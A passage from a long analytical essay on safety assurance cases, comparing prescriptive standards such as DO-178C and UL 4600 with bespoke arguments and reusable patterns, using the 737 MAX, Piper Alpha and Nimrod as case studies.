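Many advantages of standards come from how people write them, and a community-endorsed template would share those advantages. A committee can pool experience and set a minimum level, which Rushby calls a solid "floor", below which a developer who follows the document is unlikely to fall. The meetings behind DO-178C were open to the public by law, so outsiders could watch and object.

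The same process is slow. The committee that revised DO-178B began meeting in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and regulators officially recognised the result in 2013. It took this long even though the committee was told to stay compatible with the previous edition where possible, and so produced an update and some supplements rather than a new document. A committee that also had to agree on reasons would probably take longer.

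Templates and standards can also both fit a system poorly. Rushby notes that a generic standard can demand too much work in some areas of a system and too little scrutiny in others. The lack of scrutiny may go unnoticed, since the developer only has to show that the evidence satisfies the standard. A misfit should be easier to notice with a template, because it should appear as a side condition that is false for the new system. This works only if someone has written that side condition and someone checks it.

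Aviation may also be unusually easy to standardize. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and major innovations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep up. Rushby doubts that one standard would work as well for medical devices, because they vary so much. Templates for individual types of product are a sensible response to that variety, but they don't help a slow committee keep up with faster innovation.

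Committees also give influence to whoever can attend. A large manufacturer can spare an engineer for six years of meetings much more easily than a small one can, and compatibility with the old edition favours companies that have already invested in complying with it. This doesn't show that anyone distorted DO-178C. But people who write a template would have more power than people who write most standards, since they would also decide what counts as a good reason and often how much evidence is enough. Outsiders can at least challenge the reasons a template publishes, which is difficult to do with a standard that gives none.

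### Aviation's safety record

People usually defend standards by citing aviation's safety record. Rushby's favourable verdict in 2015 echoed one from 2011, when he wrote that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Software had even prevented crashes, because improved ground-proximity warnings had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

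Rushby named several other safeguards that might explain the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons inform later designs and rules. Relatively few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Aircraft manufacturers work closely with their suppliers, and company engineers approved by the FAA check compliance throughout development. He worried that outsourcing was already weakening some of these safeguards.

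He also gave a rough calculation of how little the guidelines might be contributing. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the life of an aircraft type. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition has to occur less than about once in 10^9 hours. But the objectives in DO-178B concern correctness and not failure rates. To connect the two, Rushby considers the chance that software is imperfect, meaning that it would eventually suffer a safety failure if it ran for long enough:

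P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

If software really fails less than once in 10^9 hours, and this is due entirely to the guidelines, then the chance of imperfection must be around 10^-9. Rushby was sceptical, because several incidents suggested a failure rate for recent software of perhaps 10^-7 per hour or worse. Aircraft also go through extensive system testing, which might plausibly bring the chance that imperfect software fails below 10^-3. That would leave a chance of imperfection of about 10^-4, which is 100,000 times higher than the first estimate. He offers this only as a possibility, and acknowledges simplifications such as treating rates and probabilities alike. But it shows how software could have a good record even if the guidelines contribute much less than they appear to.

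The record has also changed since then. FierceElectronics' *Killer software* describes the flight-control software MCAS as a key factor in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, came after Rushby's statements of 2011 and 2015 and Holloway's similar statement that no fatal commercial accident had been attributed to a software error. Anyone repeating those statements now would need to say what "software error" means.

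Software can be faulty because its code doesn't do what the requirements specify, or because the requirements specify the wrong thing. The known problems with MCAS are mostly of the second kind. MSDN Magazine reports that it was designed to activate on data from a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. It could also move the stabiliser on the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, whereas the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA gave a figure of 0.6. Relying on one sensor is a decision about what the system should do, and perfect programming would not have corrected it. The changes that FAA (2020) reviewed for the aircraft's return to service included a flight-control software update, but this doesn't show that the original code was faulty, because engineers also have to change correct code when its requirements change. The crashes are therefore not good evidence of the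 coding errors that DO-178C is meant to prevent, though the MCAS code may still have contained some.

This supports a narrow claim about DO-178C but weakens the broader one about standards. Other guidelines, ARP 4754A and ARP 4761, cover system development and safety assessment, which produce the requirements. In *Boeing* (2019), a news report published shortly after the second crash, the company said that the 737 MAX had gone through the same FAA requirements and processes as all its previous aircraft. Either those processes let a dangerous design through, or they failed to ensure compliance. It is therefore inconsistent to excuse DO-178C because requirements are outside its scope and then cite aviation's overall record as a vindication of standards. Documents were also not the only problem, as SCSC attribute the accidents to failures in design, maintenance, operation and regulation.

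Rushby had already identified this weak point. By 2011, reports and anecdotal evidence indicated that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Holloway and Graydon likewise warn that a developer who follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. A template like that of Wassyng and colleagues, which has the correctness of the requirements as one of its top subclaims, would at least require the case to address this problem. But it would not have revealed that 0.6 was the wrong number, and an argument based on that figure could look sound to a reviewer without access to the current design.

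### UL 4600 and the demand for an argument

DO-178C requires evidence but doesn't include the argument. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires the developer to supply an argument but doesn't provide one. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards and testing organisation, developed it with the company Edge Case Research. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as explicitly non-prescriptive about the overall design process and safety method.

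The developer has a lot of freedom. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that even the meaning of "safe" is up to the safety case's author, who must then show that the vehicle achieves it. To make omissions less likely, UL 4600 has extensive lists of prompts on what to consider, including unusual operating conditions.

UL 4600 fixes some claims and some minimum evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft of the standard that went to a vote. A developer who claims that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well must report at least how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The developer must then supply the reasoning from those rates to the claim. A car that misses 1% of pedestrians in individual camera images might be fine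 if the misses are scattered, because it will usually detect the person in the next image. It would be dangerous if it missed the same person in every image. A template could include a side condition about this, whereas under UL 4600 the developer or an assessor has to think of it.

UL 4600 avoids some of the drawbacks of a template. Its committee did not have to agree on one argument for every autonomous vehicle, and developers of a novel design don't have to fit it to somebody else's reasoning. But developers get less help, and assessors may face a different argument each time. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that UL 4600 offers criteria for judging a safety case but no process or requirements for constructing its argument. They also find that manufacturers' public safety reports often leave the argument implicit. Those reports may be less complete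 than the safety cases assessors see, so this is only weak evidence about the cases.

They respond by moving part of the way towards a template. They draw on the literature and their own experience to derive ten requirements for the structure of an argument, then propose a generic outline that meets them. The outline has separate parts for the product, the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the argument itself. It specifies which kinds of argument a developer should make but leaves most of the detailed reasoning open. A small group from one university, a truck manufacturer and a testing company produced it, so it hasn't yet had the wide scrutiny that is supposed to make a community's template trustworthy.

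## The case for bespoke assurance cases

UL 4600 deliberately leaves the argument to the developer. British safety law has taken a similar approach for decades, and the reasons for that approach are also the best reasons for building an assurance case around one system.

### Goal-setting regulation and Piper Alpha

Goal-setting regulation sets an aim and requires operators to show how they meet it, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the solution. The prescriptive rule that followed the Hartley Colliery disaster required two shafts or outlets for every seam. A goal-setting rule might have required mine owners to show that miners could still get out if any one exit collapsed. The two-shaft rule is easier for an inspector to check but useless to someone designing an oil platform, where people may have to leave by helicopter or lifeboat.

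The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how the country moved away from prescriptive safety rules. Lawmakers used to write separate rules for each industry, usually after accidents, and could not realistically keep up with new technology. Lord Robens led a government review that began in 1970 and resulted in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set general principles for employers. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them to show compliance.

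Offshore oil was slower to change. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old system as one rigid set of rules that inspectors enforced on every installation. The Department of Energy ran this system and was also responsible for getting oil and gas out quickly. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, the department stuck to narrow rules made under a 1971 act even though the 1974 Act formally applied offshore. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, thought the department's approach had held back offshore safety by "many years".

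Cullen's inquiry lasted 13 months and produced 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990), which the government accepted in full (Hansard, 1996). The new safety case regulations took effect in May 1993. Every installation now needed a safety case that the regulator had accepted before operations began, supported by goal-setting regulations (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

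Cullen wanted rules that fitted each platform better, but he also described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". On this view, the operator is the first reader a safety case must convince, and the regulator is an important second.

*The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, a conference paper from BP, describes how the offshore operators' association worked on shared guidance for protecting platforms against fires and explosions, in agreement with the regulator and contractors. Goal-setting regulation therefore allows operators to use community knowledge, including templates, but does not allow them to treat compliance with somebody else's document as sufficient.

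Operators might use their freedom to do less. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, accused the industry of this, writing that companies dismissed any rule with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to gain discretion. This seems like a serious problem for bespoke cases in general. If the operator chooses both the argument and how much evidence is enough, the system depends heavily on a regulator who is able and willing to reject a bad case. A template with fixed acceptance criteria would give that regulator clearer grounds for rejecting it.

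### What a bespoke argument offers

The most basic reason to build a case for one system is that hazards depend on the system's design and setting. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this works because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft do much more varied jobs, some inherently dangerous, so the Authority's manual calls for a single argument covering the aircraft, the people and the environment.

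Hazards can also come from combinations of parts that are individually fine. A committee can list fuel leaks and hot pipes as dangers, but somebody has to look at the particular aircraft to discover that a fuel valve vents just ahead of a bay containing a hot pipe, as one did on the Nimrod discussed below.

A bespoke case also lets developers concentrate their effort on the largest risks. Rushby, despite his doubts about bespoke cases, agrees that fitting the argument to the system could provide stronger assurance at lower cost, because the developer can drop unnecessary work. Suppose a system has 50 hazards, five of them account for 90% of the risk, and the team has 1,000 hours. Dividing the time equally would give those five hazards 100 hours in total, whereas a team that knew which five they were could give them most of the 1,000.

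Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) write in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* that safety cases encourage developers to carry out only the activities that reduce risk, but that this doesn't always happen. Their remedy was a catalogue of reusable argument patterns, which suggests that some developers need outside help to get the main benefit of a bespoke case.

Bespoke assurance cases can also accommodate new technology sooner than templates can. The committee behind DO-178C needed more than six years for what was mostly an update. A developer with a new kind of sensor can write an argument for it now and see whether the regulator finds it convincing. With only a template, the developer would have to wait for a revision or force the sensor into claims written for older sensors. A committee writing a template also has no agreed structure to adopt. The SCSC Assurance Case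 Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which practitioners and academics wrote by consensus, acknowledges that no structure for an assurance case is universally agreed to be correct.

A bespoke argument for new technology does not necessarily deserve much confidence. Rushby reports that doubts about the trustworthiness of safety cases are greatest when some of their elements are novel, and his worry about scarce reviewers is also most pressing in those cases. The need to accommodate new technology is therefore a good reason both to allow bespoke arguments and to check them more carefully than usual.

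### What the builders learn

Perhaps the most interesting argument for bespoke cases is that the people who build one learn how their system could fail. If a template supplies the claim "the pump's software is free of common run-time errors", an engineer can start supporting it without first asking what could go wrong with the software. An engineer writing a case from scratch has to ask that question, and may think of a problem that the claim doesn't cover.

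This knowledge is useful in both design and operation. The Military Aviation Authority notes that if a team starts the argument early, designers can remove a hazard while the design is still cheap to change. Operators and maintainers can also see how their work supports the argument, and so notice when part of the argument is wrong. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists more structured thinking by clinicians about risk as a potential benefit.

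Some evidence for this comes from the railways. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts testimony from Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry, citing personal experience, that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives said they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were. A report Cullen commissioned argued that employees who help to produce a safety case will be more committed to its arguments.

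The people giving this testimony have relevant experience and agree with each other, but none of them compared teams that used templates with teams that didn't. They mostly compared employees with consultants. Employees who fill in a template could still learn a lot, particularly if they have to look for other hazards themselves and justify each side condition. They could also learn about dangers that none of them had met before.

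There is still some reason to think that templates would reduce learning. In an article summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, Tim Kelly warned that organisations should be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. Their authors may be forcing the issues into a previously accepted structure and thinking only about what it already contains. Template users would need some incentive to look beyond the template, and deadlines discourage them from doing so.

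### The wheel-braking comparison

Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety researchers associated with the University of York, compared assurance cases, which make an explicit argument, with prescriptive certification in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013). They described how a developer could gain assurance in the software of one aircraft wheel-braking system either by producing an assurance case or by following prescriptive guidelines.

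An invented example shows how the two differ. Anti-skid software releases a brake when a wheel is about to lock. One hazard is that a faulty sensor makes the software release the brakes on a wet runway when no wheel is skidding. An assurance case might start from this hazard and work down:

- Claim: a single faulty speed sensor cannot cause the software to release the brakes.
- Reason: the software releases them only if two independent sensors agree.
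- Evidence: tests in which engineers made each sensor fail in turn.

Under prescriptive guidelines such as DO-178C, the developer would instead work through the objectives for the software's level. The same sensor tests might appear in both sets of documents. A reader of the assurance case can see which danger the tests address and can object that water might affect both sensors at once. Under the guidelines, the tests count towards a general objective, but the developer must also carry out checks that someone writing an assurance case might never have thought of.

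Hawkins and his co-authors concluded that a successful regime has a role for both approaches. They emphasised that an explicit argument is crucial for explaining how the evidence supports safety, even when the developer follows a prescriptive standard. Their worked comparison was done on paper, without rival teams or a count of the faults each approach caught, so it doesn't show which produces safer brakes. The York researchers had also done much to develop safety case methods, so their support for arguments was to be expected, and their support for keeping prescriptive guidelines is more informative.

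According to Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, some developers comply with a standard and believe that this is enough, although experts do not agree on what standards should contain. Others build an assurance case but ignore the experience and "body of knowledge" that standards provide. Kelly thinks that both groups lose confidence they could have had, and that the sensible course is to combine the approaches. This weakens the case for a purely bespoke argument as much as the case for pure compliance. A developer gains nothing by rediscovering that pump software tends to suffer from buffer overflows if the community already knows it.

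### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned a review from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

According to the review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a fuselage bay, and ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines. Engineers had created this danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority points out that, on this account, the overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed.

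New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

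The finished case contained factual errors about the very part of the aircraft where the fire started. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

- The case relied on a system for detecting and suppressing fire in that area. There wasn't one.
- It described the hot duct as being in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It relied on insulation around the ducts. The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing altogether from some sections.
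- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational aircraft were having about one a fortnight.

The leak estimate was far too low. If we read it as a rate for each aircraft and assume that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, it implies one leak every hundred years. The actual rate of one a fortnight is about 26 a year, or 2,600 times as many. The maintenance records were enough to catch this error without a sophisticated argument.

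The case included the fire hazard, as H73, but BAE Systems had not properly assessed it. The company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of this unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

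The people who should have checked the case did little better. The ministry had a relatively junior person manage the project, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

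Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is an extreme example of confirmation bias, since the people writing the safety case believed they were documenting something they already knew. There was also pressure from above. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes years of reorganisation and a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. An internal report warned in 1998 that falling resources conflicted with the demands on the ageing fleet, but officials dismissed its concerns as uninformed.

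Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and how. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The armed services and their regulator would produce them internally, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, notes that the review also led to the creation of the independent Military Aviation Authority.

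### What Nimrod is evidence for

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. We can't test this, but it seems right to me because somebody could have found the errors by inspecting the aircraft, asking its crew or reading the leak records. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence against outsourced paperwork, and it fits the claim that people who know a system should build its case.

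But moving the work in-house isn't enough. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, but his review's summary shows that the ministry's team completed the last phase and made the fatal misjudgement about H73. That team was closer to the aircraft than an outside consultant would have been, but apparently still too far from the crews and mechanics at Kinloss, who had the relevant knowledge.

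The "home-grown" requirement also concerns who writes the safety case rather than how its argument is structured. Mechanics at Kinloss could have met it by filling in a template, whereas a distant contractor would not meet it even with a completely original argument. Nimrod is therefore much weaker evidence for bespoke cases over templates than it first appears. Some of Haddon-Cave's other criticisms do apply to templates. He complained that military safety cases tended to follow the same mechanical format, and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. A template that somebody can complete without knowing the aircraft would encourage both practices.

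Supporters of templates can cite Nimrod too. Its safety case was written for one type of aircraft, with an outside adviser, and was still badly wrong. Rushby cites it when explaining why people doubt certification based on safety cases. A good template might have required an inspection record for every fire-protection system the case relied on, a comparison of each estimated leak rate with service records, and a rule against signing off a case while hazards were still open. Each of these would have exposed a serious error if enforced. However, QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read, and people who do that could also sign off a template without checking the evidence.

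We can't tell from one disaster how often either approach fails. We would also need to know about the bespoke cases that led someone to find and fix a hazard, which rarely make the news. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies suggesting that evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight is generally lacking, so the missing comparison is a problem for both sides.

The Military Aviation Authority favours bespoke cases. Its manual deliberately provides no template that somebody could fill in "with minimal critical analysis", and leaves the choice of technique to the people responsible for the aircraft. It gives them a checklist for describing how they will use the aircraft, a general model of what a case should cover, and a worked example of an argument, captioned as "not intended as a template".

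## The intermediate position: building a specific case from reviewed parts

A developer can assemble a case for one system from pieces of argument that the community has reviewed, which is a middle course between adopting a template and writing a bespoke argument.

In *Safety Case Patterns*, a paper from the late 1990s, Kelly and McDermid started from engineers' existing practice of copying passages from old safety cases into new ones. The copying was haphazard. Engineers missed good arguments they could have reused, pasted others into systems where the assumptions no longer held, and kept no record of where an argument had gone, so a faulty one could spread. Kelly and McDermid proposed writing down successful arguments with notes on when they apply. They preferred adaptable examples to fixed rules and did not want to define whole reusable safety cases.

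Small pieces can also attract more reviewers than a whole template. Few people outside the industry will read a template for infusion pumps, but an argument about static analysis is useful for pumps, cars and aircraft, so specialists in static analysis have a reason to check it. However, Kelly and McDermid found that while some patterns worked across many industries, others, such as one for complying with a particular nuclear principle, were useful only in their own.

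### GSN patterns and critical questions

A GSN pattern can cover an extended section of an argument. One pattern by Kelly and McDermid addresses the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It classifies hazards as intolerable, tolerable or negligible. The developer must show that no intolerable risks remain. For each tolerable risk, they must show that the hazard is unavoidable if the system is to provide some benefit, that engineers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive.

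The notes attached to this pattern describe mistakes that are easy to make. If the definitions of the three groups leave a gap, a hazard could fall between "tolerable" and "negligible" and have no argument covering it. The definitions of "disproportionate" and "negligible" also have to agree, because it makes no sense to keep spending money on a risk that is already negligible. Even after filling in the pattern correctly, the developer still has to support six kinds of claim.

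The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) calls for similar notes with every pattern, including common pitfalls and, where useful, previous uses. These notes help a reviewer but don't show that anyone has reviewed the pattern. Kelly and McDermid's pattern listed one known use, on an industrial press, and had no worked example yet. The club also keeps an online catalogue of previously published patterns, some of which need updating. Inclusion in a catalogue like this is weaker than community endorsement. Hawkins and colleagues tried their software patterns on two real projects and found that they suited different types of system and stages of development. This is decent evidence that the patterns are usable, though it comes from the team that developed them.

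*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) proposes ten argument schemes for computer safety, several of them based on Kelly's patterns. The idea of a scheme comes from informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning. Each scheme sets out a common form of argument, with "critical questions" that reviewers can use to probe its weak points. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree.

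One of these schemes calculates the probability of a hazard from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. One critical question for this scheme is whether the root causes are independent. Suppose a hazard occurs only if two valves both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the hazard occurs once in a million demands. But if both valves depend on a power supply that fails once in 10,000 demands, the hazard is about 100 times as likely as calculated.

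Another scheme covers arguments from historical data, like the one used in the Nimrod safety case to estimate how often fuel would leak. It has five critical questions, one of which is whether modifications have made past experience irrelevant. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That's plausible, but they illustrate each question with a criticism from Haddon-Cave's review, so Nimrod is not an independent test of whether the questions work.

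Critical questions also depend on somebody taking them seriously. An engineer facing a deadline can answer "Is the list of hazards complete?" with "yes" and move on. That is harder if the answer is a claim in the argument that needs evidence.

### CAE blocks and their side conditions

CAE blocks make this change. They are much smaller than patterns, and each covers a single argument step. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived them by analysing the structure of real cases. There are five, illustrated here with an infusion pump:

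- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. The pump is safe because each of its components is safe.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. The installed software is correct because an identical copy is correct.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The pump is accurate" becomes "the pump delivers within 5% of the set dose".
- Calculation works out a value, such as the battery life from the battery's capacity and the current that the pump draws.
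- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it, such as a test report.

A block generally has a place for a side condition. Logically, a side condition is just another subclaim, because "if the side condition holds, then the subclaims imply the claim" is equivalent to "the side condition and the subclaims together imply the claim". Drawing it separately lets a reviewer see at once what the step depends on.

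A substitution step, which replaces one claim with another, can fail if its side condition is false. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 around the engines. Replacing "the fuselage has more damage than the engines" with "the fuselage needs armour more than the engines do" has the side condition that the returning aircraft were representative of all aircraft that were hit. They were not, because aircraft with badly damaged engines tended not to return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were few holes.

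### In the air, on the ground and in transition

Decomposition is the most common way to simplify a large claim, but it is easy to get wrong. In an invented example, a developer divides a claim about the software that controls an aircraft's brakes by operating mode, because braking in the air and failing to brake on a runway are both dangerous.

- Claim: the braking function is safe throughout the flight.
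- Subclaims: it is safe in the air, safe on the ground, and safe in the transition between them.
- Completeness condition: at every moment, the aircraft is in one of these three modes, as the subclaims define them.
- Adding-up condition: if the function is safe in each mode, it is safe over the whole flight.

If both conditions hold, the subclaims guarantee the claim. If either fails, all three subclaims can be true and the aircraft can still crash.

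An accident shows how the completeness condition could fail. Yuan and Kelly describe a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. The system was designed to brake only once both sets of wheels were on the ground, to prevent braking in the air. A crosswind had tilted the aircraft, so it landed on only one set. The brakes did not work for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and started to burn.

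Suppose the developer in the invented example had defined "in the air" as no weight on either main landing leg, "on the ground" as weight on both, and "transition" as the instant when weight comes onto both legs together. Engineers could test the function thoroughly in all three modes and find nothing wrong, but an aircraft that rolls on one leg for nine seconds is in none of them. Counting the possible combinations would reveal the gap. Each leg either carries weight or doesn't, which makes four combinations, and the definitions omit the two in which only one leg carries weight.

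The developer could instead define "transition" as everything that is neither air nor ground. The list is then complete by definition, but the subclaim about transition is false, because transition now includes landing on one leg. This is an improvement, since somebody has to provide evidence for that subclaim. It only helps, though, if the people testing the transition realise how much it includes.

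The adding-up condition depends on what "safe" means. If it means that the software never applies the brakes in flight, the condition is easy to satisfy. If the software never does this in any mode and the modes cover everything, then it never does it at all. But suppose "safe" means that the chance of a dangerous failure is below 10^-9 per flight, and the developer shows that the chance is below 10^-9 in each mode. Then all we know about the whole flight is that

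P(failure) ≤ P(air) + P(transition) + P(ground) < 3 × 10^-9.

The evidence supports a limit three times weaker than the one claimed. The developer can fix this by giving each mode a share of the total, such as 0.2 × 10^-9, 0.5 × 10^-9 and 0.3 × 10^-9.

One mode can also affect the next. Suppose the brakes work up to 600°C, landing heats them by 400°C, and taxiing to the gate heats them by another 250°C. An engineer who starts each analysis with cold brakes will conclude that landing and taxiing are both safe, but an aircraft that lands and taxis straight to the gate will overheat its brakes. To make the step valid, the analysis of each mode has to start from the worst state the previous mode can end in.

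A pattern, a critical question or a block could each prompt the developer to think about these conditions, but none of them contains the specialist knowledge needed to identify which modes an aircraft has, or which properties add up across them. The community could also write down and review that knowledge.

### Assurance 2.0 and its theories

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for more rigorous assurance cases, the reviewed parts are called "theories". A theory is a self-contained justification of an assurance method. It explains how the method works, what claims it can support, and what has to be true for it to work. Experts write and review each theory separately from the assurance cases that cite it.

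In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby use testing as an example. A developer argues that a test process is sound because the test procedure and the way of judging the results are sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The side condition is that nothing else could make the tests misleading. Supporting this condition properly requires knowing all the ways a series of tests can go wrong, which amounts to a theory of testing. Developers currently often make up that theory while writing a case about something else. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have testing specialists develop it once, so that others can check and reuse it.

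*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example from Holloway. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's version argues that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These claims all seem reasonable, but it is unclear whether they are enough. Answering that properly would take accident statistics and research on young drivers, which would overwhelm the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would put this material into a "theory of driving safety by young men". The case for Tim would cite the theory, give reasons to trust it, and show that it applies to him.

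Bloomfield and Rushby explain their approach by comparing two ways of reusing code. Most tools treat a template like a macro, whose text is copied into each program that uses it. The copied argument becomes part of the new case, and reviewers have to justify it again along with everything else. They treat a template like a subroutine, which programs call without copying. The theory and its justification stay in one place, and each case refers to them. If the community has already accepted the theory, reviewers don't have to re-examine its internal reasoning, but they do have to check where it came from, whether it suits the system, and whether the evidence is good enough.

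Some side conditions can act as preconditions, which the developer must satisfy before using the theory. For example, Honeywell's CLEAR is a notation for writing requirements, with tools that check them. A theory about those tools is useless for requirements written in another notation, so it makes sense to confirm the notation before doing other work.

A finished case would therefore consist mainly of theories, with some bespoke argument and some "glue logic" to hold the pieces together. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend first developing even the bespoke parts as reusable theories. They and their colleagues have a prototype tool that can search a library of theories and automatically generate parts of a case.

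This approach could save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose a case has 300 argument steps, of which 240 come from 12 accepted theories, and each theory has five side conditions. Reviewers would have to examine the other 60 steps and those theories' 60 side conditions, instead of all 300 steps. These numbers are invented, and the saving depends on having a library of theories that people trust. Bloomfield and Rushby describe theories as "ideally" pre-certified but do not establish who would certify them. Outside reviewers have used Assurance 2.0 to examine an AI safety case, but that doesn't show a shared library would work.

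It may also be hard for experts to agree on a theory. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one for MC/DC, but DO-178C leaves out one of the purposes that Rushby thinks MC/DC serves. But a theory of one method should be much easier to agree on than a rationale for all 71 objectives, and people who disagree about the rest of the guidelines could still use the theory.

### Should the subclaims guarantee the claim?

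In Assurance 2.0, interior steps, which lead from subclaims to a higher claim, should be deductive whenever possible. A step is deductive if the truth of the subclaims and side conditions guarantees the higher claim, and inductive if it only makes the claim more likely. For example, "The function is safe in every mode we thought of, so it is probably safe" is an inductive step.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason for favoring deductive steps is that an inductive step contains a doubt that nobody has identified. If the subclaims don't guarantee the claim, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and whatever is missing could be a safety flaw. Making the step deductive forces the developer to find it. They accept that a case will have gaps while engineers are still designing the system, and suggest marking each gap with an unsupported side condition that reads "something missing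 here", so that nobody forgets it.

The premises of a finished case are only reasonable or plausible, so its conclusion is too, and proponents of this approach don't claim that the case is a mathematical proof. This style of argument is called "natural language deductivism", a name that was originally an insult. The philosopher Trudy Govier used it to stress that the style misrepresents informal argument, in which people often have good reasons that don't guarantee their conclusions.

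The Safety-Critical Systems Club similarly describes assurance arguments as "generally inductive". Its standard gives the example of a driver travelling at 80 mph, so we conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit. The conclusion fails if the car is on a private road. We could add a side condition that the road is public, but the driver might still be a police officer answering an emergency call. The standard says that it is always theoretically possible to find another exception to an inductive argument, and warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

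I think this objection is right that making a step deductive only moves the doubt into a premise. Bloomfield and Rushby would make an argument over hazards deductive by adding the side condition that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered them in combination. Their suggested evidence for this is that the team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, which does not guarantee that the list is complete. A reader who sees a valid proof may also trust the conclusion more than the premises justify.

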